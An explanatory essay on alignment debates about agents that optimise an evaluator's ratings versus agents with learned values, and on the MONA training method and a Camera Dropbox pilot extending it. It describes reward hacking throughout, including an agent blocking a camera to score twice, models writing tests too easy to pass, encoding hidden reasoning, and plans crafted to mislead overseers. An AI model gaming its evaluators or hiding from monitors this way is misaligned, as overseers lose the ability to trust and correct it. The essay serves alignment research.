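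People do something similar. Turner says he usually considers at most three plans, and he would not choose to go through every idea that might terrify or unhinge him to check that he hadn't overrated any. He thinks most thoughts are probably safe but some are dangerous to think, particularly any that someone has optimised against the thinker. An agent that wants something in the world has a reason to avoid the dangerous ones, while a grader-optimiser seeks them out because its evaluator makes the biggest errors on them.

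One commenter, Vivek Hebbar, sketched a more formal version, in which U is what the agent really wants and E is its fallible way of judging plans. The agent can use E to judge the plan "search widely and do whatever E rates highest". This plan gets a low rating because, according to E, such a search would find something that E rates very highly but U does not.

Turner liked the sketch but doubts that people have anything like U. He thinks a person's values are a large collection of influences on her decisions, and that losing or altering a few usually does little harm. He gives the example of a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If the man knows this about himself and doesn't start out in that house, he can stay away from it. His kindness doesn't have to hold in every possible situation, because he isn't looking for the ones where it fails.

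But avoiding a weakness requires knowing roughly where it is, or at least which ways of searching would expose it. An agent that is too confident in its own judgement would rate the wide search highly and go ahead.

Turner accepts that such an agent can make mistakes. He agreed with a reader's suggestion that the hard-working child might read popular neuroscience, ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him work harder, and die. He also thinks that one part of a mind can mislead another, as when somebody who wants a gold-plated laptop tells himself that buying it will help the economy. He claims only that the agent would not look for such mistakes on purpose.

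### Does this only move the problem?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought Turner had compared a flawed version of one design with a successful version of the other. In nearly every proposal, people supply information about what is good, and that information shapes which plans the AI follows. Strong selection will turn a small error in this process into a bad outcome, whether the error is in the evaluator, as in a grader-optimiser, or in the values the AI learned, as in Turner's preferred design.

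Shah asked why the mother would not get an "almost-value-child", who values doing difficult things and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. An AI meant to value diamonds could go wrong in the same way. Its trainers might mistakenly reward it for producing pictures of diamonds or for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks. It might then make diamonds as long as that was the easiest way to get pretty, transparent rocks, and later fill the universe with quartz.

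He also denied that considering only two or three plans gives any safety by itself, because some process must first have generated those plans. A town that receives only three sets of drawings is not much safer if the three architects have spent their careers learning what panels like. A planner that generates three very unusual plans lacks the protection that a quantiliser gets from starting with ordinary behaviour.

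Turner had two main answers. First, he said that an AI doesn't need perfect values. He thought an AI with Shah's present values would do about as well as one with the values Shah would reach after long reflection. Shah more or less agreed, but he was worried about an AI that had learned to want something else. Second, Turner said that Shah had asked how to give an AI the right values but not how to build a grader-optimiser correctly. If both efforts succeed, one AI wants high evaluations from an evaluator that cares about diamonds, and the other wants diamonds. Turner thinks that only the second will make diamonds.

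That is a good argument for preferring one target to the other, but it doesn't show that people can hit the target. Turner's evidence that they can is that some people do care about working hard for its own sake. He has also suggested training an AI by rewarding it when it collects diamonds. After a long exchange, he summarised how difficult he and Shah seemed to think each step was:

| Step | Turner's view | Shah's view, as Turner understood it |
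|---|---|---|
| Making an AI that wants high evaluations | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Getting good results from it | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Making an AI that acts on chosen values | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Getting good results from it | Hard | Hard |

Shah did not think this settled much, because he still could not tell which designs counted as grader-optimisers. Turner had published a sketch of a program meant to avoid being one. It repeatedly proposed five changes to a plan and accepted a change if it increased the predicted number of diamonds. This looked to Shah like a program for getting a high score from a diamond evaluator. Turner considered grader-optimisers a poor bet, while Shah thought it was unclear which design was better.

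Another commenter pointed out that Turner's AI decides for itself what counts as a trick. It might see a brilliant new way of making diamonds where its programmer would see a loophole. If the AI and its programmer understand "diamond" differently, they are still in conflict, even though no part of the AI is trying to fool another part.

Turner answered a similar point by saying that having different values is not the same as attacking someone's judgement. If his child likes mocha and he likes latte, the child isn't searching for drinks that Turner overrates. That is fair for coffee, but an AI that never tried to deceive anybody could still do something its programmer would consider a disaster, such as filling the universe with quartz.

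Dai raised the example of cults and crazy ideologies. People don't usually set out to fool themselves, and most consider only a few ideas at a time, yet dangerous ideas spread often enough to affect whole societies. An AI as capable as a society might have to search as much as a society does, and so come across as many dangerous ideas. Turner replied that in most of these cases somebody else had optimised the idea to win converts. Dai thought many of the ideas had come from people honestly trying to answer hard questions. Turner conceded that dangerous thoughts might be more common than he had supposed.

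The distinction between looking for an evaluator's errors and merely being vulnerable to them still seems useful. A planner that comes across a misleading plan will often reject it for some other reason, or never develop it, whereas a grader-optimiser will search for ways to make it more misleading. However, training is also a search, through possible planners instead of plans. If trainers keep whichever planner gets the best ratings, they may keep one that optimises for ratings, and they couldn't detect this from the ratings alone.

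Turner does not object to rating an AI during training. He distinguishes between the signal that shapes an agent and what the agent ends up wanting. One commenter gave the example of a simulated robot trained with human feedback to do a backflip. The robot presumably learns to do backflips, not to seek good ratings for them. We can be less sure of this with a more capable AI that knows who is rating it and why.

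### Agents that act on approval

Christiano had earlier proposed an "approval-directed agent", which takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly after long consideration. It chooses one action at a time and doesn't pursue a long-term goal of its own. Any long-term planning comes from the overseer, who approves of an action because she expects it to have good results.

Turner counts this as a grader-optimiser but accepts that it searches a much smaller space. If an agent has ten options at each of twenty steps, there are 10^20 complete plans, but the agent compares only ten actions at each step. He expects few problems when the list of actions is that short. The problems return if an action can be three paragraphs of English, because there are about 10^1200 possible 300-word sequences from a vocabulary of 10,000, and some of them may be extremely good at misleading the overseer.

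Christiano was more hopeful. He thought that if the agent was cleverer than its overseer expected, the only problem would be that it couldn't use all its intelligence to devise excellent plans. He considered this serious, but thought people could fix it by experimenting, without nasty surprises. This is plausible for small, separate actions, but for long persuasive texts it depends on how easily the overseer can be misled.

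### Rewarding a step before the result is known

*MONA* (2025), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues including Shah, turns a closely related idea into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", meaning a short-sighted agent with a far-sighted overseer.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that come after it. This teaches an agent to plan ahead, but also to use tricks that take several steps to set up. In MONA, an overseer forecasts how useful each step will be, and training rewards the step according to that forecast rather than its eventual result.

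Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, writes the quantity that training tries to increase at time t as the expected value of:

A(s_t, a_t) + γA(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + … + γ^(h−1)A(s_{t+h−1}, a_{t+h−1})

Here A is the overseer's approval of taking action a in situation s, γ is a number no greater than 1 that can give later steps less weight, and h is the number of steps the agent takes into account. When h = 1, only the first term is left, and the agent learns to take the action the overseer approves of most at that moment.

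In one of the tests, Camera Dropbox, a simulated agent moves around a small grid where it is meant to make one delivery in view of a camera. It can also block the camera with a box, which removes the penalty for misbehaving and lets it score twice. If each delivery earns one point, blocking the camera leads to two points instead of one, so the agent learns to do it under ordinary training. Under MONA, the second point can't reward the earlier step of blocking the camera. The only reward for that step is the overseer's forecast of how useful it will be, and she has no reason to think it will help with the delivery.

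It is enough that she sees no benefit in the step, even if she doesn't suspect a trick. An examiner who looked only at the results would have a harder job, because the trick's results look excellent.

The other two experiments used language models and had only two steps each. In one, a model wrote tests for a program before writing the program itself, with the risk that it would make the tests too easy to pass. The other involved loan applications and the risk that a model would hide its reasoning by encoding it. Farquhar and colleagues report that MONA can prevent multi-step tricks that ordinary training causes, even when nobody can detect them, and that it uses no more information than ordinary training has.

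MONA's main drawback is that, by design, the agent will not learn a brilliant strategy if its first step looks pointless to the overseer. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe the aim as agents whose long-term plans follow strategies that people can predict. Suppose an unusual foundation would let a town add a second floor to its library for almost nothing in ten years' time. Ordinary training could discover this by trial and error in a simulation. MONA could do so only if the overseer saw the point of the foundation or the agent managed to explain it to her. People usually want a powerful search because it can find ideas they wouldn't have had themselves, and those are the ideas MONA is most likely to miss.

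### When a model does the approving

How well MONA works also depends on how the overseer makes her forecasts. If she waits to see what happened and approves of whatever turned out well, the camera trick earns approval again and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. The original paper predicted that safety would worsen as approval depended more on results, but left measuring this to later work.

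Heath, an independent researcher, began work on this problem in Camera Dropbox by replacing the exact approval with approval from trained models. One model predicted the probability that a step belonged to the intended behaviour, another predicted the probability that it belonged to the trick, and the agent's reward was the difference between the two.

| Training | Agent used the trick | Agent behaved as intended |
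|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best trained overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data released with the original work. The agent in the last row never cheated, but it also usually failed at the task. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it probably hadn't trained long enough to learn to cheat. Heath also attributes the poor performance to too little training and presents the results as a pilot.

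The trained overseer also differs from the original idea because it needs labelled examples of the trick to learn to predict which steps belong to it. Somebody must therefore already know what the trick looks like, whereas MONA is most valuable when nobody knows this.

Even a perfect version of the method would not prevent a trick that fits inside a single step. If an AI submits a complete plan for a city and training rewards it according to the overseer's forecast of how good the city will be, it can still learn to write plans that produce overly optimistic forecasts. To gain much from the method, people would have to build the city in stages and judge each one afresh, and no stage could be so complicated, or so persuasively described, that it was as hard to judge as the whole city.
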